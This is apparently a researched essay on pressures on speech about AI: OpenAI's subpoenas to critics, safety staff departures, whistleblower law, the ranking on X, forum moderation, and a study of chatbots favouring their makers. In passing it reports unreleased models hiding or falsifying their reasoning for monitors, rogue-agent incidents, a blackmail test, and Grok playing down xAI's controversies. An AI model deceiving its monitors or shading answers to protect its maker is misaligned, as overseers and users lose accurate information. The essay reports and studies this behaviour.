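Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether the world was ready for AGI, resigned in October 2024. He thought a company could reasonably limit what its staff publish, but wrote that OpenAI's limits had become too much for him. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economists elsewhere in the company, according to Fortune.

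A year later, four people told a reporter that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* named one of those who left as Tom Cunningham, who departed in September 2025. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. He declined to comment to Wired. According to Gizmodo, he joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

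OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also "build the solutions". This policy could delay the most important findings. If the economists found that AI was wiping out jobs for new graduates and OpenAI had no remedy, officials would need that result more than one that came with a solution.

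By then Amodei had already warned publicly that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but OpenAI's economists could add evidence from inside the company about how people use ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI held back without seeing the unpublished studies.

### Subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics made criticism expensive, although they did not forbid anyone to speak. Elon Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and the lawsuit allowed OpenAI's lawyers to demand documents from outsiders.

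In August 2025 a process server went to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to know who had funded him, when and how much, and wanted all his documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston had published a long report on the company that drew on confidential talks with former employees, so full compliance could have exposed his sources. OpenAI also asked for his communications with journalists, according to The Decoder. Johnston said OpenAI could have seen from public tax forms that he had raised less than $75,000 the year before, so any funding from Musk that year would have been small.

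*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, which had three employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received a subpoena. The subpoenas included a request for Encode's communications about SB 53, the California safety bill it was supporting. Lawyers who worked for free saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Calvin called it "the most stressful period of my professional life", according to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

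Kwon answered that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor and wanted to know who was behind the groups that had taken Musk's side. That was a fair question, since Encode had filed a brief against the restructuring and the Future of Life Institute, another recipient, had accepted $10 million from Musk in 2015. But asking about Musk's money didn't require a list of every donor or the records of a campaign for a state law. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect. The magistrate judge also objected to how much OpenAI was seeking, and at the end of August she blocked further inquiry into Musk's offer to buy the company (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

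The critics kept talking. Calvin's account of the subpoena spread widely on X, and California enacted SB 53. Johnston avoided handing over everything, but every insurer he approached refused to cover his legal costs, at least one because of the dispute. He called this "another way of constraining speech". Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

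Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, complained that the press was covering the subpoenas instead of OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed that October. If she is right, the subpoenas drew more attention to OpenAI's critics but less to their main criticism.

### Dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the AI industry. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* quotes posts in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts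 ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported wider doubts, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said that the models had been hard to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, and others wanted all training of new models to stop. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

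OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Staff can evidently say in public that AI is dangerous. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman has praised a proposal to limit it. The people who spoke anonymously to Mills were describing confidential tests and criticizing their bosses. Because they are anonymous, readers can't judge how common their doubts are. Even if 25 of them worked at Anthropic, they would be about half a percent of its more than 5,000 employees, though they may include the people who know the models best.

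Outsiders were blunter. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, joined scientists and others in signing the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signers wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that they included Nobel and Turing Award winners, but also Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes freely available models, and the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos. Some signers had interests in the matter too. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

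*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic ended that day worth about $1.76 trillion, so the warnings had not deterred investors, although its value later fell toward $1 trillion.

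### Share sales and staff speech

US securities law restricts how a company promotes itself while it is registering shares for sale, so that investors rely on the prospectus instead of publicity. This "quiet period" covers the company and people speaking for it. Outsiders can say what they like, as Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* points out. A researcher who posts that her employer's models are dangerous does little to promote its shares, but cautious lawyers may still ask all employees to say nothing. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, but its alignment lead still posted his warning in September.

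Once a company's shares trade publicly, an employee who knows about a serious unreported incident may not sell shares based on that knowledge or tip off someone who will. Anthropic considered requiring all staff to sell only under plans fixed in advance, partly so that it could keep sharing information freely inside the company, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Insider trading law does not bar an employee from telling the public about an incident, but the confidentiality terms in her contract usually do.

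The shares also give employees a reason to keep quiet even when no contract requires it. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, wrote on the day of the listing that many staff were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. If an employee holds $10 million in shares and her public warning lowers the price by 1 percent, she loses $100,000. That is a far weaker deterrent than the one Kokotajlo faced, since he expected to lose all his shares, and it disappears once she has sold. A listing may therefore free some people to speak.

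OpenAI's employees will have to wait longer for a public listing. In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and the listing is now expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Until then, staff and former staff can sell their shares mainly when the company arranges a sale, which gives it some power over them even without the old exit agreement.

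### Scientists and companies that spoke

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Nobody had forbidden him to speak. But if a scientist of his standing was careful about what he said while Google employed him, less secure scientists probably are too. Hinton had sold a company to Google ten years earlier and could easily afford to leave. He became one of the most widely quoted people on AI risk, and Google's response was polite.

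Companies also publish facts that embarrass them. Anthropic reported the blackmail test in 2025, and OpenAI published an account of a cyberattack on Hugging Face that Mills attributes to unreleased models. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was still revealing activity by rogue agents when California's attorney general subpoenaed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission later subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents.

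Anthropic's disclosure of the blackmail test is stronger evidence of openness than OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself, so OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose it. Nobody outside Anthropic would have heard of the blackmail test if the company had kept it quiet.

Candor can hurt companies as well as employees. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash", among other problems.

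### Skeptics among the worried

Salvaggio, who described skeptics apologizing for their doubts in policy meetings, also writes that believers in AGI have treated his skepticism as a failure of imagination or even of empathy. He explains that people who bring their own vocabulary to a discussion mark themselves as outsiders, and that anyone who insists AGI is implausible may seem to be bringing politics into a conversation among engineers. Skeptics therefore risk losing influence and perhaps invitations. But no contract or lawyer stopped him from publishing this under his own name.

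It is hard to tell this kind of pressure from ordinary disagreement. A skeptic who calls the technology "hopelessly stupid", as Salvaggio did in October 2025, would now have to explain how an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. People may respond coolly to him because they think he is wrong. They would be suppressing his view only if they excluded him regardless of his arguments.

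### Legal protections

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train the largest models. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. It also may not use a contract to prevent these reports. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

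The law would have helped hardly any of the people in these cases. Gebru and Cunningham were concerned with bias, energy and jobs, not catastrophe as the law defines it. Johnston and Calvin did not work for an AI company. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a researcher like Coxon who trained models. It does not protect anyone who talks to a reporter, so the employees among Mills's sources could not rely on it. Kokotajlo might have been protected, but only for reporting to officials or managers.

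Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud on shareholders. Anthropic employees can now invoke it if they believe the company misled investors about its safeguards. That rule generally doesn't cover private companies such as OpenAI, but no company may use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a securities violation to the SEC. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. The law also gives people a financial incentive to report, since a person whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money.

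In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover employees and contractors across the AI industry and void agreements that waive its protections. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

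### Cases that never become public

The company that silences the most people may not have the most known cases. Suppose one company restricts 20 employees with loose agreements, and a quarter of them talk to a reporter anyway. Another restricts 100 with strict agreements, and one in twenty talks. Reporters will find five cases at each. Companies in China barely appear in these reports, but that doesn't show that their researchers speak freely.

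Reporters are more likely to cover a sheriff's deputy interrupting Calvin's dinner to serve a subpoena than an author deleting a paragraph after a polite email. OpenAI appears in so many of the known cases partly because it is the most famous AI company and because Musk's lawsuit keeps it in court.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports that employees make under SB 53. A low number of reports could mean that staff have little to report, or that they don't trust the system. A list experiment would better measure how many employees keep quiet, without requiring anyone to admit it. A researcher would give a random half of a company's staff four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half would get the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety concern for fear of the consequences". If the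 first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 percent of the staff would have kept quiet.

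## Studies of platforms, moderators and chatbots

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he explained his fears about AI in a thread on X (formerly Twitter). Within two days the thread had more than 100 million views and had prompted many news stories, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). X's rival Threads has more daily users, but AI researchers and executives use X to announce and argue over developments before most other people hear of them.

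A platform can affect how many people see a thread like Coxon's in three ways. Its software ranks posts, so some appear at the top of millions of feeds and others almost nowhere. Its moderators, who are often volunteers, can remove posts or restrict the people who write them. And its chatbot can answer a question itself, so that the user never reads what other people wrote.

### What X's feed shows people

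X's users can choose between a feed of posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, and a "For you" feed, in which software picks and orders the posts and adds many from accounts they don't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The 4,965 people who finished then answered questions about politics. X had no part in the experiment, so it could not influence the design or hold back the results.

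Switching to "For you" changed the opinions of people who had been using the chronological feed. Of those who had to switch, 25.2 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switchers were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. On all the questions about policy and current events combined, they had moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Their party loyalties did not measurably change.

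Moving people the other way, from "For you" to the chronological feed, had no measurable effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who use "For you" start following accounts they find there, especially conservative activists, and still see those accounts after switching. That could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. But "For you" is X's default, so the quarter of participants who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

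Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Traditional news outlets wrote about 27 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed but only 11 in the default "For you" feed. The number from political activists rose from about 22 to 27, and the number from entertainment accounts rose from 42 to 52. If posts about AI follow the same pattern, people on the default feed see less than half as much AI coverage from news outlets and somewhat more from political activists.

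None of the questions was about AI, and X has changed its software since 2023. If the findings about politics also apply to AI, someone who joined X during the uproar over Coxon's thread would have followed some alarmed accounts and would keep hearing from them after it ended, while someone who joined in the week of an impressive product launch would have followed enthusiasts.

### Posts that link to evidence

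Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, used the view counts on posts to look for visibility reduction, which users often call shadow banning. This is when a platform shows a post or account to fewer people without removing it. They studied two large collections of posts, one from 2022 and 2023 about military aid to Ukraine and one about the 2024 US election. They divided each post's views by its author's number of followers because popular accounts get more views.

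The median post about Ukraine without a link got 0.246 views per follower, while the median post that linked to a news outlet got 0.033, less than a seventh as many. The gap was smaller for election posts, with medians of 0.056 without a link and 0.012 with a news link. The political leaning and reliability of the linked site made little difference.

This could matter a good deal in arguments about AI, because many of them depend on papers. People arguing over whether a safety test was well designed need readers to look at the test, whichever side they take. If ten people each posted a link to a study and ten others, with as many followers, posted a bare assertion that the study is wrong, the assertions would get about 88 percent of the views at the Ukraine rates. Neither risk-focused people nor skeptics would gain as a group, but people whose case fits in a sentence would have an advantage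 over those whose case needs a document.

Galeazzi and colleagues could not see X's software, so they could not prove that it caused the gap. Readers may simply find posts with links less interesting. But the software can penalize links even if nobody has written a rule against them. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* reports that the code X released in January 2026 predicts 19 kinds of engagement, but not whether a reader will click on an outside link. A post's score is a weighted sum of such predictions:

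score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each *p* is the predicted chance that the reader will do something, such as like or repost, and each *w* is how much X values it. Suppose a like counts 1 and a repost counts 2. If 8 percent of readers click through to a paper, but only 1 percent like the post and half a percent repost it, it scores 0.02. A glib remark that 3 percent like and 1 percent repost scores 0.05. The paper engaged more people, but the remark ranks higher. A writer can post a screenshot of the paper instead of a link, but readers who want to check it then have to find it themselves.

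Some accounts also did much better than others like them. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, got a median of 0.084 views per follower, twelve times as many as the Russian state outlet RT, although their readers were about equally likely to repost. Twitter had been withholding RT's account in the European Union because of sanctions, and this would lower RT's views without any change in ranking. But it does not explain why Trump got more than four times as many views per follower as Kamala Harris, even though her viewers were more likely to repost.

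The researchers found no such gap between whole communities. Ordinary users who supported Trump got a median of 0.049 views per follower, and those who opposed him got 0.048. People who interacted with low-visibility accounts did not get fewer views. A critic of AI companies therefore can't infer from getting few views on X that the platform is suppressing critics, particularly if her posts are full of links.

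### X's owner and his AI company

Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. He would gain if X's users thought worse of his rivals or heard less criticism of Grok. That gives him a motive to interfere, but it does not prove that anyone has. Coxon's thread reached an enormous audience, which is some evidence that X does not suppress warnings about AI in general, but the companies it attacked were Musk's competitors. We would learn more by seeing how far the same warnings spread if an xAI researcher posted them about Grok.

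Musk's account seems to affect which posts people see on Twitter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compares the chronological and algorithmic feeds that the same people would have seen at the same moment in February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the platform. In a group of 376 users, balanced between left- and right-leaning, 94 had Musk's posts in their chronological feed and 179 had them in their algorithmic one. Accounts that Musk replied to or reposted also gained more from the algorithm, as did accounts that posted agitating material. Right-leaning accounts gained too, but their advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for these differences and for verification status. Musk may reply mostly to accounts that are already gaining attention. If his replies do help, he can enlarge the audience for a claim about AI even by arguing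 against it.

X publishes much of its ranking code but withholds parts needed to check it for favoritism. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced each decision in the 2025 release back from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running system depends on something X had withheld. For example, the released code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero in place of the real values. Grok can attach 13 labels to each post, and some of them feed into filters and ranking, but the release doesn't include the criteria for labels such as "low quality". If Grok tended to apply that label to complaints about xAI, readers could not tell from the code.

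The code shows that money once bought visibility. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts from paid blue-check subscribers by four for their followers and by two for other readers. A subscription cost about $8 a month, which nearly anyone with strong feelings about AI could afford, so the boost favored motivated people more than rich ones. The 2025 code no longer applies these multipliers, but it still passes the checkmark to the ranking model, and outsiders can't see what effect this has. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, X has since rebuilt the system on Grok's technology, so even the 2025 code is out of date.

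Nobody appears to have published an audit of how X treats posts about AI, but one would be feasible. Gauthier and colleagues collected about 268,500 posts from each of X's two feeds, the chronological one and "For you". If one post in a thousand criticized xAI, a chronological sample of that size would include about 270 of them. If X's software showed such posts a quarter less often in "For you", that sample would include about 200, and chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. The auditor would also have to count posts that criticized OpenAI and Anthropic, in case the software demoted all complaints about AI companies equally. X has made this kind of work difficult, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data.

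### Moderators on AI forums

Reddit's volunteer moderators can exclude an opinion completely, as r/Bitcoin's moderators did with support for bigger blocks. According to the Latin Times, the founders of r/accelerate set it up as a pro-AI alternative to forums they thought too skeptical, such as r/singularity and r/futurology. Notifier's directory of Reddit communities, *Subreddits Similar To*, includes a description that appears to be r/accelerate's and begins "No decels or neutrals allowed". A "decel" is someone who wants AI to develop more slowly. At least one forum for AI's opponents permanently bans people who celebrate AI and won't take it back.

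In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate said they had banned more than 100 people who believed, after long conversations with chatbots, that they had made an incredible discovery or created a god (404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*). These are the forum's best-known bans, and they had nothing to do with this rule. The banned users were, if anything, too enthusiastic about AI. One of the moderators blamed chatbots for flattering unstable people, so a pro-AI forum was also publicizing a harm that AI does. The number of bans on a forum is therefore poor evidence of which opinions it suppresses.

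Rules about AI-generated content are different from rules about opinions on AI. An art forum can ban AI-generated pictures and still let its members say whatever they like about the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) looked for rules about AI-generated content in more than 300,000 Reddit communities.

LessWrong is a forum focused on AI risk. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Members vote each other's posts and comments up or down, and a member's karma is the net total. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes how karma limited posting as of January 2025. New members were limited to three comments a day and two posts a week until their karma reached 5. Members with negative karma were limited to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. They were limited to one comment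 a week if their comments from the past month also had a net score of −30 or lower, with at least five people voting against them.

These rules do not mention anyone's conclusions, although the site has "particularly high standards" for new members who write about AI. The moderator who designed the limits also answered members who think others downvote them for disagreeing with the majority. He thinks this sometimes happens, but that most such people have written something badly argued or ignored the standard replies. Well-written criticism does very well. For a long time the most upvoted post on the site was an attack on the Singularity Institute, as Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called.

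But the moderator also says that poor posts which agree with the consensus usually gain a few votes, while equally poor posts which disagree usually lose a few. Over many posts, this could make a large difference. Suppose two new members, one who agrees with the consensus and one who doesn't, each write five good comments and fifteen mediocre ones. Each good comment earns 5 points, whichever side it takes. Each mediocre comment earns 1 point if it agrees with the consensus and loses 2 if it disagrees. The member who agrees ends up with 40 points and can post freely, while the other has −5 and can write only one comment a day. Visitors to the forum will soon read much more from the first member, even though both wrote equally well.

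In April 2024 Gerald Monroe, a member whom the moderators had restricted, suspected that his views on AI were the reason. For *What's with all the bans recently?* (2024), he checked about fifteen other restricted members, found at least four who were very worried about AI, and dropped the theory, perhaps too quickly. If 60 percent of active members are that worried, then about nine of fifteen people restricted without regard to opinion should be too, so finding only four in total would have supported his suspicion. Monroe did not record what most of the others thought, so his list isn't enough to tell whether he was right.

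Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he tries hard not to build an echo chamber and holds himself to a higher standard before restricting someone who disagrees with him. He is willing to judge people's reasoning but not their conclusions. This policy may well limit his own bias, but it does less to limit bias among voters. At the time, the site was testing a rule that flagged members after about five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, and moderators then restricted about 60 percent of those flagged. If high-karma members are mostly risk-focused, the list of flagged members will be one-sided, however fairly the moderators treat each person on it.

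Moderators keep a forum on topic when they apply rules about subject or manners equally to everyone. They suppress a view when they remove a comment that they would have kept if it had reached the opposite conclusion. By this standard, r/accelerate suppresses a view, but it does so openly, and the people it turns away can go to r/singularity, which has about 3.8 million members according to the directory. LessWrong's written rules don't suppress a view, but its votes may. A hidden bias on LessWrong could mislead more people than an open one on r/accelerate, because readers can discount a forum they know is partisan, while LessWrong presents itself as a place for careful reasoning.

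A researcher could measure the tilt by asking outsiders to grade the quality of several hundred comments about AI without seeing the votes, then comparing the karma of skeptical and risk-focused comments that received the same grade. If the moderator's account is right, good comments should get about the same karma on either side, but poor risk-focused comments should get more than poor skeptical ones.

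### Chatbots on their makers

People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, and a company that makes one has an interest in what it says about the company. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots play down their makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and links upvoted on the technology site Hacker News. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 different prompts. One prompt asked how the story reflected on the company's chief executive, and others asked whether it was a reason to regulate the company more or to cancel a subscription. Other AI models, which weren't told which model had written each answer, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how openly they discussed the bad news.

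Comparing the grades directly would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals than others. Suppose Grok's answers average 3.4 on stories about xAI and 3.0 on stories about other companies. That 0.4-point gap might just mean the xAI stories are milder. But if the other companies' models average 2.8 on the xAI stories and 3.0 on the rest, the xAI stories are, if anything, more damning, and Grok's tilt toward its maker is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 points. The largest possible tilt is four points, so Grok's partiality would be 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Finke and Casper used a statistical model that works roughly this way and also allows for differences between prompts and between graders.

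| Company | Partiality toward itself | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four companies' models favored their makers by more than chance could plausibly explain, and the other three did not. OpenAI's tilt is about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale. Nobody would notice that in a single conversation, but every copy of the model would have the same tilt. Grok's is four times as large and sometimes easy to see. The researchers showed Grok a blog post about its habit of checking Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asked how they should change their dealings with xAI. Grok answered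 "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency.

The measure cannot distinguish a model that is lenient toward its maker from one that is harsh toward its maker's rivals, because both would produce the same gap. Either bias would serve the company's interest, but a reader would want to correct for them differently. The models may also have treated the stories as a test, since Claude's answers questioned whether a story was genuine in about 22 percent of the samples on Anthropic and 9 percent of those on other companies. The researchers found so few stories about the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they had to add more by hand.

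At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least partial, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. The companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models.

Finke and Casper suggest three explanations, more than one of which may be true. A company may have trained its model to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by training on text from its own employees, who tend to think well of it. Or the model may have worked out for itself that its maker's reputation is useful to it. They cite, as possible evidence of intent, the document that sets out Anthropic's aims for Claude, which tells Claude to be careful about causing the company reputational harm. But that passage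 is about harm from Claude's own actions, and it is doubtful that a frank answer about a news story counts. The evidence about xAI is stronger. Its head of engineering acknowledged in February 2025 that someone had changed Grok's instructions so that it would disregard sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

The researchers had interests too. AISST, a student group at Harvard that works on AI safety, paid for the study, and the researchers thank Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, for ideas and feedback. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the main experiment and published their code, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives the desired answer. Choosing harsh stories about OpenAI would not by itself have made its models look partial, because the researchers gave every company's models the same stories.

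These stories were about companies' scandals, not about whether AI is dangerous. A researcher studying claims about AI risk could instead ask models questions on which the companies' interests conflict, such as whether 10²⁵ operations is too low a threshold for regulating a model. Sacks attacked that threshold as Anthropic's idea. If Claude's answers favored it more than other models' answers did, and Grok's favored it less, users of Claude and Grok would get slightly different pictures of the same bill.

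Claude's newer models were the only ones that sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made them and that their answers deserved some skepticism for that reason. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of interest".

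## Surveys and forecasting records on employers and past positions

People who work for AI companies may also hold views that favor their employers. Their public statements can't show how strong this bias is, because employees may not say everything they think. Anonymous surveys get closer to what experts believe. If working for a company shifts people's beliefs in its favor, surveys should find that industry researchers see less danger in AI than academics in the same field do.

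### Researchers in industry and universities

The largest survey to compare answers from industry and academia is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All of them had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The median respondents in industry and academia both gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

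Industry respondents gave somewhat higher probabilities to good outcomes than academics did. Grace and colleagues asked people to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run results for humanity. The median in industry was 12.75 percent for "extremely good" and 30 percent for "on balance good", compared with 10 and 25 percent among academics. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in both groups.

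The matching medians of 5 percent are weaker evidence than they seem. People who have to name a small probability usually pick a round number, such as 1, 5 or 10 percent, so many industry researchers could be slightly less worried than academics without changing the median. "Industry" also presumably included people at banks and carmakers, whose pay doesn't depend on what the public thinks of chatbots.

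Some factors that have little to do with money made a bigger difference than employer. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 10 percent for extinction, twice the figure for Europe and North America. Answers also varied with wording: the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the date for being able to take over every occupation was 2116. Because two similar questions produced answers 69 years apart, the survey could easily miss a small effect of employment.

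Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey. Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, but the invitations described the subject vaguely so that worried researchers would be no more likely than others to answer. The survey's age is now a bigger problem. Respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, three years later. The same people might give very different answers today, and the answers from industry and academia might no longer match.

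A 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts found a clearer split on a question closer to the companies' interests. Sixty percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Company researchers may know better how careful their colleagues are, or they may not want to think badly of them.

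A newer survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also separates out people who work on AI safety. It asked 111 experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
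| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they were less dismissive on the other three statements. These differences could easily be due to chance, since the averages probably come from only seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14.

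The safety researchers' answers differ so much from the other respondents' that chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of these researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's study. People also seldom take up safety research if they think the risks are overstated.

### Skepticism and unfamiliarity

Field thinks some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. About 63 percent of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to seek things like its own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

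Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In his experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, including an argument by Stuart Russell about why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, Russell's argument should have raised concern more than the article did. Views barely changed, and Field found no reliable difference between the readings. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

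Skeptics can make the same complaint, that the other side hasn't done the reading. The most worried people in Field's survey knew slightly less about technical machine learning than the others. In Grace's survey, about 55 percent of researchers thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

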